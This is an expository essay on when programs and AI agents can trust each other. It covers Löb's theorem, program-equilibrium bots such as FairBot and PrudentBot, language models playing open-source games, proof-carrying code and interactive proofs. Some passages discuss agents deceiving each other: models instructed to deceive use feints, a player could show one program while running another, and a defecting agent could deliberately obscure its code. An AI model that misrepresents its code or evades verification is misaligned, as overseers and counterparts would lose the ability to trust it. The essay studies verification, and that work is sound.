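Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction* in 2016. A computer can run it, but far too slowly to be useful. It treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as market prices and adjusts them over time so that no trader with a fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The method learns from patterns as well as proofs. For example, it comes to assign equal probabilities to a distant digit of π being 5 or 3. It also comes to assign a high probability to its formal system having no contradiction in proofs up to a very great length, although it can't prove that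 there is none at all.

None of this yet shows that a probabilistic agent would choose not to modify its successors. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that probabilistic agents would trust themselves. The paper aims to prove this for agents that maximise expected utility. It defines one agent as *trusting* another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time.

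The paper's agents use *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose the fund's agent can lock in on Monday what it will buy on Friday. Under the paper's assumptions, locking in a purchase is worth the same as freely making that purchase on Friday, so it is worth no more than the best purchase available on Friday. The agent knows that on Friday it will choose whatever it then rates highest, and it expects this choice to turn out at least as well as the best one it can identify now. It therefore sees no advantage in locking anything in, even though it doesn't know what it will buy.

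Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. The agent must know how good its Friday choice will be before it knows what it will choose, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. Each self-modification can also change only one future decision. They had hoped to use logical induction for a more realistic version, but its early probabilities can be almost anything, so it makes little sense for an agent to ask what it would have committed to at the start.

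The theorem also allows an agent to modify itself when it is indifferent between doing so and not. It concerns trust between versions of an agent with the same goals and the same initial beliefs. A thief who plans to empty the fund on Friday can trust his Friday self for the same reasons. Demski and colleagues hope such theorems will eventually help people decide when to trust AI systems, but a person reading an agent's code can't assume that the agent shares their goals.

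### Whether practical agents face the obstacle

Several of Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that any of this matters for practical AI. One thought the problem probably doesn't arise for probabilistic reasoners who judge their own reliability by the same kinds of evidence people use. Another expected agents to use logic when it is useful, but not to rely on theorem proving as their basic way of reasoning.

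Soares agreed with much of this. He said advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people more or less manage to trust themselves. But he argued that rules of thumb approximate some ideal method, and if the ideal method fails, the approximation probably won't work well either. He added that arguments like Gödel's aren't confined to systems based on logic. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* also claims that many of the obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics.

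The evidence for this claim is fairly weak. The procrastinating system of Christiano and colleagues is infinitely powerful, and the paradox concerns a goal with no deadline. An agent with limited computing time and a record of its past mistakes may not approximate such a system. Gödel's theorem causes no difficulty for a person who hires a fund manager based on references and past results.

A better reason to care about proofs is that small risks accumulate when an agent replaces itself many times. If each replacement has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault, a thousand replacements have only a 37% chance of introducing none. A probabilistic agent can therefore accept each replacement with 99.9% confidence and still probably fail. Errors don't accumulate this way when each replacement is proved safe in a sound formal system. This may be why MIRI, in its agenda, expects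 agents to want something like formal verification for dangerous changes to themselves, even if they do most of their reasoning in other ways.

### What a human reader has to accept

A person reading the fund agent's code can reason in a stronger formal system than the agent's. If the agent checks its proofs in ordinary arithmetic, for example, a reader who accepts ZFC can complete the three-step argument, because ZFC proves that ordinary arithmetic is sound.

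If the agent uses ZFC itself, the reader has to assume that ZFC is sound. Most mathematicians would readily do so, but the agent can't remove the need for this assumption by disclosing more code or more proofs in ZFC.

Often, though, the reader only has to check one proof. If the agent supplies a finished proof that its program never makes an unapproved payment, it doesn't matter how the agent reasons or what other proofs it might accept later. The reader doesn't even have to believe that the axioms are true, because the conclusion is a safety property. Someone who doubts that very large infinite sets exist can accept a proof that uses them, as long as they believe the axioms are consistent.

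Checking each proof can also be enough for a rule about single acts, such as "no single trade can lose more than 1% of the fund", if a checker outside the agent's control examines a proof for every trade before it goes through. The agent can then rewrite its suggester without anyone's approval, because later trades must still pass the same checker. Anyone who leaves the checker running without reading every proof themselves relies on proofs they haven't seen, but for a rule this simple the checker can probably use a very weak proof system that nobody doubts.

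If a goal makes today's decision safe only when later decisions are good, the reader must accept the agent's logic in advance. "The fund never runs out of money" is such a goal, because a sensible purchase today can be ruinous if the agent handles it badly next year. Someone who hands over the fund permanently relies on every proof the agent will ever accept. If the agent can also replace its checker, they rely on whatever formal systems its later versions choose. They could reasonably insist that the agent ask before moving to a stronger system, because each one adds a new assumption.

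This argument assumes that the code makes the agent wait for a valid proof. An agent that runs on a neural network usually has no such line of code and no identifiable system T, so the argument fails at the first step. Designers could make the network the suggester and put a conventional proof checker between it and the bank. Without the checker, the reader can judge the agent only by its record and its weights. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, but such a judgement isn't a proof.

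## Programs that read each other's code before they act

So far, a person or a builder has read the code, but another agent can also read it before making its own decision. Suppose two pension funds each own a large part of the same struggling company, and each fund's agent must decide whether to keep its shares or sell them. If both keep them, the company recovers and each fund gets 2 million. If both sell, the price collapses and each gets 1 million. If only one sells, it gets 3 million and the other gets nothing. Each fund does better by selling, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both sell than if both keep their shares. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Here, keeping the shares is *cooperating* and selling them is *defecting*.

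The agents might escape the dilemma by showing each other their code. A very simple program shows that this can work, at least for clones. The online post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* wrongly suggests that even clones can't do this, because an agent can't reliably analyse its own code either.

### Cooperating with exact copies

```
CliqueBot:
    read the opponent's program p
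    if p is identical to this program, cooperate; otherwise defect
```

CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this check, because whether two texts are identical is not a semantic property. A program can reconstruct its own text by a standard trick, so CliqueBot can compare its code with its opponent's. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate with each other, and neither ever cooperates with a defector.

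Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and traced the idea to earlier work by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz made the idea part of a general theory. He defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium because if one fund replaced its CliqueBot with any other program, the other fund's CliqueBot would sell, and the first fund would get at most 1 million instead of 2 million.

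This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both copies will defect if one has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A designer could give CliqueBot a list of approved texts, but someone would have to decide beforehand which programs to include.

Another idea is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld found a way around this in 2019:

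```
    with probability 5%, cooperate
    otherwise run p on this program's text and do what p does
```

When two copies meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a 5% chance of ending it, so the chain contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy it. A fund that always sells against this program averages 1.1 million, because it gets 3 million 5% of the time and 1 million otherwise, so it would do better to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes this program among several that cooperate with themselves in equilibrium.

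*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes simulation as more practical than proof. A program that simulates its opponent also responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike. But Tennenholtz showed that programs that compare their source code can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, and Cooper and colleagues prove that simulating programs can't match this range unless they share a source of random numbers.

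### Two programs that wait for a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out for itself whether an unfamiliar opponent would cooperate. Let T be ordinary arithmetic, as a formal system:

```
FairBot:
    read the opponent's program p
    search for a proof in T that p cooperates with FairBot
    if there is one, cooperate; otherwise defect
```

If T proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

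The outcome is harder to predict when FairBot meets FairBot. Each seems to need the other to commit first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and reports that all of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

Two FairBots playing each other both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Let S be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot is written to cooperate if T proves that its opponent will, and here the opponent is FairBot. So T can prove, just from the code, "if T proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle for an agent building its successor, T then proves S. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

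The proof also works when two programmers write different versions of the program, F1 and F2. Let A be "F1 cooperates with F2" and B be "F2 cooperates with F1". T can prove from the code that if T proves B then A is true, and that if T proves A then B is true. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each, so T proves "if T proves 'A and B', then A and B". By Löb's theorem, T then proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues add that the two versions can use different formal systems, as long as both systems contain a suitable common part.

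### An opponent that always cooperates

Barasz and colleagues think FairBot makes a mistake with CooperateBot. A fund that knows the other will keep its shares in any case could sell and get 3 million instead of 2. Their improved program adds a test:

```
PrudentBot:
    read the opponent's program p
    search for a proof in T that p cooperates with PrudentBot
    search for a proof in T+ that p defects against DefectBot
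    if there are proofs of both, cooperate; otherwise defect
```

T+ is T plus the axiom that T is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so it fails the second test and PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot passes the second test, but only because PrudentBot uses the stronger system T+. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if T proved that DefectBot cooperates. T would then be inconsistent, because it also proves that DefectBot defects. T can't prove its own consistency, but T+ can prove that T is consistent, so T+ proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot and FairBot therefore each cooperate if T proves that the other does, and they cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself.

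A program can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot just by checking how its opponent will treat it, because T proves that both will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues prove that, within their framework, any program that provably cooperates with FairBot and doesn't test how its opponent treats a third party must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" defends PrudentBot's ruthlessness in exploiting CooperateBot by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus could have mutated into something that put you in hospital but didn't, and nobody thinks they should repay it by infecting their friends. The comparison is less convincing when CooperateBot acts for people, such as the members of a pension fund, because exploiting it then harms them.

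### Searches with a limit

Nobody could run these programs as written, because a program can't search through infinitely many proofs and then report that none of them works. Critch therefore limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters and asks whether two such programs still cooperate.

Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem that limits proof length. The ordinary version doesn't settle whether FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, if f grows fast enough, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and f(k) is k.

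How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when T has to prove that the proof exists. Critch expects that, in a well-designed system, the new proof's length grows only in proportion to the original's. In that case f only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of the logarithm of k, as k itself does. T must also be able to write large numbers compactly, such as in binary, and to use abbreviations.

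One general proof covers every large k, so neither FairBot has to follow the other's search, which takes far more than k characters to describe. Applying the proof to a particular limit in T takes only a few more lines to name the number. If the limit is 10^100 characters, its binary form takes just 333 digits, so the proof fits easily within the limit.

Critch extends this to any two agents that cooperate if they find a proof that the other will, provided that each agent's limit is large enough and increases with the length of its opponent's code. The agents don't have to share a design or a programming language.

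The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold, and the search could be hopelessly slow even for short proofs. With 50 possible characters, there are about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 characters. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the results for programs like these in Lean. AI agents wrote most of the formalisation, which is about 159,000 lines long. The researchers describe the programs' own searches as computationally impractical, and worked out the programs' behaviour by proof, without running them.

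### When it pays to be easy to read

None of this conflicts with Rice's theorem. FairBot with a limit is a sound but incomplete verifier that defects whenever it can't verify that the other program will cooperate, so it will defect against some programs that would have cooperated.

Suppose the other fund submits a program that first runs Antihydra for 2^38 rounds, sells the shares if Antihydra stops, and keeps them otherwise. People have already run Antihydra that far without it stopping, so we know this program would keep the shares. But nobody knows a short proof of this, so a FairBot with a modest limit would probably find none and sell, leaving the other fund with nothing. The other fund could get 2 million by deleting the test, which never changes what its program does.

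Duclaux and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a program cooperates with every opponent except one particular program. It recognises that program by searching for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent is that program. Against FairBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. To prove that it will, FairBot has to show, within k characters, that no such proof exists. Whether this is possible depends on an open problem about the lengths of proofs. If the program compared the two texts directly, it would behave the same way, and a FairBot with a large enough limit could prove that it would cooperate.

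An agent that wants FairBot's cooperation therefore has a reason to be *legible*, meaning written so that others can easily prove things about it. The objection from Rice's theorem doesn't account for this incentive. The opponent's designer chooses the program and loses money if nobody can understand it.

This incentive depends on what a program does when it can't prove how its opponent will act. Critch and others have also studied CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot's rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same as before, with S as "CupodBot defects against CupodBot".

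The outcome of FairBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their formal system. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in either program gives the other. The system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the same exchange turns any proof into another of the same length. FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot defects. The exchange turns each of these statements into the other, so if the programs have equal search limits, either both searches succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because FairBot would then cooperate even though there was a proof that it defects. So both searches fail, which means FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. FairBot gets 3 million because CupodBot can't find a proof that it defects. An agent that intends to defect therefore has a reason to make its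 code hard to analyze when the other program cooperates unless it can prove defection.

Being easy to understand doesn't always help an agent either. CooperateBot is as simple to understand as a program can be, and PrudentBot exploits it for that reason. To get PrudentBot's cooperation, an agent must make it easy to prove that it will cooperate with PrudentBot and would defect against DefectBot.

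Someone could also write a program that rewards or punishes any given feature of an opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. No program does best against every opponent, so the value of legible code to an agent depends on which programs are likely to read it.

Duclaux and colleagues studied this with a library of eight programs, including FairBot under the name DupocBot. They found equilibria in which both players always cooperate, others in which both always defect, and one in which both cooperate 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot at least one time in nine, and no other program appears in all of them. The team also simulated populations in which successful programs become more common. Every population that started with a random mixture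 of the eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of those with ten programs. These results depend on which programs the library includes and on an assumption about the cases that nobody can settle. The opposite assumption still led to cooperation 95.9% of the time.

### Language models as players

Early attempts to have real programs analyse each other went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best entries in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models can read code without searching for formal proofs, so researchers have begun to test them as players.

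In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. All six models consistently defected when they played a game only once. Contracts and trusted mediators promoted cooperation best among the remedies the researchers tried, but they didn't test showing the players each other's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategic code. They showed models the code of 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs. When the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it still answered correctly for 84.2%.

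The models evidently didn't rely only on helpful names. But at 84.2% accuracy, they misjudged 38 of 239 programs, and FairBot would never mistake a defector for a cooperator. A programmer trying to mislead a reader could also do much more than rename variables. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages. In each stage, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. The programs received each other's code, and before writing its next program, each agent could study its opponent's last one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive when doing so helped. They ran each pairing ten times, in the prisoner's dilemma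 and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage, and much less after that. The agents still responded to the code they had seen, and another model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9% of their later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents settled on strategies that reacted to the opponent's moves.

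Deceptive agents used feints but didn't do much better than their opponents. When the researchers used the scores to simulate a changing population, the agents that only maximised their score took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

This is weak evidence that visible code produces cooperation, because players who meet for ten rounds can reward and punish each other's moves without reading any code. The agents seem to have come to rely on these rewards and punishments.

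Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his game, one player, the dictator, reads a short description of how the other player would behave as dictator, then either shares a sum of money equally or keeps it all. Glass wrote nine strategies, and Claude Opus 4.6 read each of the 81 pairings and decided what the dictator's strategy implied. "Share if and only if the other would share with me" came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing came eighth with 48.1, and always keeping the money came last with 40.4. Two other models made the same decision as Claude in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

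When the winning strategy in Glass's game meets itself, its description allows both sharing and keeping. The result was sharing, which Glass attributes to the model rather than to the strategy. FairBot's code also appears to allow either choice when it meets itself, but Löb's theorem proves that it cooperates.

With the sum Glass used, a strategy gains about five times as much when another dictator shares with it as it loses by sharing once, so a cooperative strategy can lose many points if others misread its description. Models can recognise the same strategy in different words, which CliqueBot can't do, but they sometimes misclassify it. The test was easy because it had only nine strategies and a model applied each description as written, so a player couldn't describe one strategy and follow another.

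### What the players take for granted

All these results assume that the code a player shows is the code that runs. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial parts of their model. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with fixed choices of program, the players can then sustain only the outcomes of the ordinary game without visible code, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. A fund that could show FairBot and run DefectBot would get 3 million from any opponent that believed it, so a sensible opponent wouldn't trust the code it was shown.

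The model also assumes that the players know the payoffs. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will produce a certain output, without considering payoffs, so its designers must already know that this output is good for them. If the company will fail whatever the funds do, a fund has no reason to keep its shares, even if its agent can prove that the other agent will keep its own. The payoffs must also include everything the players care about, such as the effect of tonight's sale on their reputations.

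In the prisoner's dilemma, it is obvious which outcome the players should try to prove. Many other games have several outcomes that both players prefer to no agreement, and each player may prefer a different one. For example, two funds splitting a profit might each submit a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its fund will get the larger share. Barasz and colleagues say that programs like FairBot turn such games into bargaining problems but don't solve the bargaining problems. They expect agreement to be even harder when three agents with full access to each other's code must divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the division.

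## Programs that come with a proof of safety

FairBot has to find its own proof that the other program will cooperate, and the search could take too long. The other program's designer could supply the proof instead, so that FairBot would only have to check it. Someone reading the code of the pension fund's agent can likewise ask for a formal proof that the agent meets a stated specification.

### Finding a proof and checking one

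Rice's theorem is about methods that receive only a program. A proof checker also receives a proof, and it answers an easier question: is this text a valid proof, in the formal system T, that this program is safe? That question is decidable, because the checker can compare each line of the proof with T's axioms and rules. If every step is small, the time this takes depends on the length of the proof. (Some systems also allow steps in which the checker runs a program, which is why Coq needed 45 minutes to check the value of S(5).)

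Finding a proof has no general time limit. Suppose someone had a formula that turned the length of a program into a limit on the length of proof worth looking for, so that every program T can prove safe had a proof within its limit. Someone else could then write:

```
q:
    use the formula to work out the limit for a program of this length
    look through every text up to that limit for a proof in T that this program is safe
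    if there is one, do the harmful act; otherwise stop
```

If q found a proof, it would do the harmful act, and T would have proved something false. So if T proves only true statements, q finds nothing and stops without doing harm. But then a step-by-step record of q's finite run gives a proof in T that q is safe. That proof must be longer than the limit, so the formula fails for q.

A reader who demands a proof of safety passes the open-ended search for one to whoever discloses the program. This usually makes sense, because designers tend to have reasons for believing their programs work that a reader would have to rediscover from the code.

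The drawback is that the reader must reject some safe programs, as the eBPF verifier does. The reader can't distinguish an agent whose designer can't find a proof, or lacks the resources to produce one, from an agent whose designer has something to hide.

### A worked example

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, built a working system of this kind and called it *proof-carrying code*. In their system, the kernel, which is the core of an operating system, checks the proof. Users want to install small programs inside the kernel because programs run faster there, but a bad one could damage everything else on the machine.

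The kernel's designers first publish a *safety policy*. In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user, and each entry contains a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry. It may change the data only if the tag isn't 0, and it may never change the tag. When the kernel starts the program, it puts the address of the tag in a. The data is at address a + 8.

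The program below adds 1 to the data if the tag allows it. memory[a] means the value stored at address a.

```
1   b := a + 8
2   a := memory[a + 8]
3   t := memory[b − 8]
4   a := a + 1
5   if t = 0, go to line 7
6   memory[b] := a
7   stop
```

Necula and Lee deliberately made the program slightly confusing. It adds 1 to the data before checking the tag and uses `a` for two different things, as a programmer might to save time.

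The next step turns the program into a *verification condition*, a statement that is true only if the program obeys the policy. A simple procedure works backwards from the last line and asks what must be true before each instruction:

- Before line 6, b must be writable.
- Before line 5, b must be writable if t isn't 0.
- Line 4 changes only a, so it adds nothing.
- Before line 3, b − 8 must be readable, and b must be writable if memory[b − 8] isn't 0.
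- Before line 2, a + 8 must be readable as well.
- Line 1 sets b to a + 8, so the procedure replaces b with a + 8 throughout.

Addresses a + 8 and (a + 8) − 8 must be readable, and a + 8 must be writable if memory[(a + 8) − 8] isn't 0.

The user then has to prove this from what the kernel guarantees. The proof needs little more than the rule that (a + 8) − 8 equals a, which turns the condition into the policy itself. On a real machine, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 2^64 − 1, the rule holds only if a starts as a valid 64-bit number, which the kernel guarantees.

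If the user had left out line 5, the condition would require a + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. That doesn't follow from the kernel's guarantees, so there would be no valid proof and the kernel would refuse the program.

When the program and its proof arrive, the kernel recomputes the verification condition from the received code and checks that the proof establishes it. Tampering therefore can't get an unsafe program accepted. If an attacker changes the code, the condition normally changes too, and the old proof fails the check. If the proof still passes, the altered program is also safe. A digital signature, by contrast, shows only who vouches for a program, and Necula and Lee point out that people can sign unsafe programs as easily as safe ones.

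### What it cost

Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C code and checked this proof in 1.4 milliseconds. They also tried four packet filters, programs of 8 to 47 instructions that choose which network traffic to pass on to an application. When the theorem prover needed no help, it found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds, while checking one took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Finding a proof therefore took thousands of times longer than checking it.

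The filters then ran about ten times as fast as filters that the kernel interpreted, checking each instruction as it went. For the filter the researchers examined most closely, the faster execution made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on their network.

None of the filters contained a loop. For a program with loops, the designer also has to supply an *invariant* for each loop, a statement that stays true every time the loop repeats. In the earlier even-or-odd example, the invariant is "x is even". Finding the invariant is the hard part. Necula and Lee had to write theirs by hand for a routine of 39 instructions, and they called this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

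They mention two other difficulties. Proofs can in principle be exponentially longer than the programs they are about, although this didn't happen in their examples, and the general problem of finding proofs is undecidable. But a designer who can't find a proof can add a check to the program itself, such as a line that stops it if an address is out of range. This makes the program slightly slower and the proof much easier. The earlier check for the trustees' approval before each payment simplifies the proof in the same way.

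For some properties, a compiler can write the proof. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) demonstrated one that translates Java programs into machine code and attaches a proof that the code respects Java's types. Java already requires programmers to write code that a type checker can verify, so the compiler only has to carry the type checker's reasoning over to the machine code.

### Small checkers for large provers

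The theorem prover in this arrangement can be huge, badly written or even designed to deceive, because the checker rejects any faulty proof it produces. Edinburgh LCF, a proof program that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, achieved this with a type system. Only a few short functions, one for each rule of logic, could create values of the type "theorem". The rest of the system could call those functions in any order. The "approved order" type suggested earlier for the pension fund protects money in the same way.

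The *trusted base* is everything unproved that must be correct for a checked proof to establish its conclusion. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proof-carrying code whose trusted base is under 2,700 lines, about a tenth of the size in other such systems. A careful person can read that much code, so someone who could never have found a proof, and can't follow it, can still have good reason to believe its conclusion.

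### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

This works only if the proof is short enough to hand over. As an earlier section explained, some safe neural networks probably have no short proof of safety, because checking networks is as hard as solving 3-SAT puzzles. An *interactive proof* can help in such cases. The verifier asks the prover a series of unpredictable questions and accepts if all the answers fit together. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary proof to a book, which the reader can't question.

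The *sumcheck protocol*, for example, lets a verifier confirm how many solutions a puzzle has without looking for them. For the puzzle "x or y", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula x + y − xy gives 1 when the values solve the puzzle and 0 otherwise. Adding up its value over all four choices of x and y gives the number of solutions, which is 3.

1. The prover claims that there are 3 solutions. It leaves x open, adds up the formula over y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, which is x + 1.
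2. The verifier checks that x + 1 gives values for x = 0 and x = 1 that add up to 3. They are 1 and 2.
3. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's claim is now that, with x = 5, the formula adds up to 6 over y = 0 and y = 1.
4. The prover sends the formula for x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. Its values for y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
5. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 5 − 28 = −23. The verifier works out 5 + 7 − 35 from the puzzle itself, gets −23 too, and accepts.

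Suppose a dishonest prover claims 4 solutions. In the first step it has to send an expression other than x + 1, such as 2x + 1, whose values for x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4. The two graphs are straight lines that cross only at x = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the verifier will almost certainly catch it at the end. In practice both sides do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so the verifier has an enormous range of numbers to pick from.

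For a 3-SAT puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses, a dishonest prover's chance of fooling the verifier can be less than 1 in 10^25, and the verifier needs only 100 rounds. If the prover shows that the puzzle has no solutions, the network that encodes the puzzle is safe. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes a machine-checked proof of the sumcheck protocol's guarantees.

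IP is the class of questions for which a fast verifier can confirm a "yes" through an interactive proof. *State of the Art Report* (2023) cites Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that IP equals PSPACE. Questions about whether a program with limited memory ever prints "bad" are in PSPACE. So for every safe program of this kind, even one with more states than anyone could visit, there is a conversation that would convince a reader with an ordinary computer.

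However, the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't guarantee that any real agent could play that part. For the puzzle with 100 variables, the obvious method requires the prover to add up about 10^30 terms. A superintelligent agent might know a better method for its own code, but it would still face the general limits on computation. The reader also has to accept a very small chance of error, and can't convince a third person with a transcript of the conversation, because a prover who knew the random numbers in advance could have faked it.

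Practical tools are beginning to use this method. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a finite system. The checker can certify its answers to a much simpler verifier through an interactive proof.

### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to act as the prover. They wanted to help people who use a model that is right 90% of the time tell whether a particular answer is right.

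Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 1,001 and 385 it is 77. The model has to supply two more numbers as its proof, in this case 2 and −5. The verifier checks that 77 divides both 1,001 and 385, and that 2 × 1,001 − 5 × 385 = 77. Any number that divides both 1,001 and 385 must also divide 77, so no common divisor is larger. No proof of this form exists for a wrong answer, so no model can produce one, however capable it is.

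A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters gave the right answer for 99.8% of pairs when it didn't have to prove anything. Amit and colleagues then trained similar models on examples of correct answers with their proofs. The first of these got 98.8% of its answers right but proved only 60.3% of them. Further training that rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof raised this to 78.3%. The best model, which was also shown intermediate steps of the calculation during training, proved 96.0% of its answers.

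Someone who accepted only the last model's proved answers would never accept a wrong one. They would reject 4.0% of its answers, most of them right, since the model was correct 98.6% of the time. The verifier is again sound but incomplete. Each proof covers a single answer, and nothing was proved about the model's 6.3 million weights.

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a separately trained model for each kind of question. It also needs a hand-written verifier, and nobody knows how to write one for most questions that people ask language models. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Hammond and Adam-Day, therefore trains the verifier as well. This could extend the idea to less exact questions, but a trained verifier has no proof of soundness unless someone supplies one, so a clever enough prover might fool it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats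 a person as the verifier and, unlike the classical theory, allows for the person's mistakes.

### Proofs about real software

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that they had written a machine-checked proof that the C code does only what its specification allows. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C. It took around 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into general tools and methods, and the team estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would take about six.

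CompCert is a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria. They proved in Coq that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program specifies. In 2009 Leroy put the whole development at 42,000 lines, three-quarters of them proofs, and about three person-years of work. Testers later found bugs in a part of CompCert that the proof didn't cover.

CompCert relies on a single proof about the compiler, while Colby and colleagues' compiler attaches a new proof to every program it translates. The reader therefore has to know that a program really came from CompCert, but doesn't need to know where a program with an attached proof came from.

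If every proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, very few programs would ever come with one. Both teams also designed their software to be verified and could write a specification for it. The code around an agent, such as its permission checks and payment system, could be a similar size, but a specification for everything the agent does would be harder to write.

### Proofs written by AI

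Language models have made proofs much easier to write. They are well suited to it because the checker catches their mistakes and shows where a proof fails. In early 2026, leading models still typically failed on their first attempt at a 20-line Lean proof of a standard mathematical statement, but succeeded when they had enough time and the right tools.

In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues released a benchmark that asks a model to write a program and prove that it meets a given formal specification. Models available at the time succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures are not a direct comparison of the three. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps, while Lean usually needs a more detailed proof. On an older set of Dafny programs that lacked only their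 proofs, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

These programs are mostly short exercises, but AI systems have also written very long proofs. AI agents wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean formalisation of open-source games, which is about four-fifths as long as the seL4 proof, although length doesn't measure difficulty. Axiom Prover, the leading system on Lean's leaderboard for difficult formalisation problems, had solved 264 of them by September 2026.

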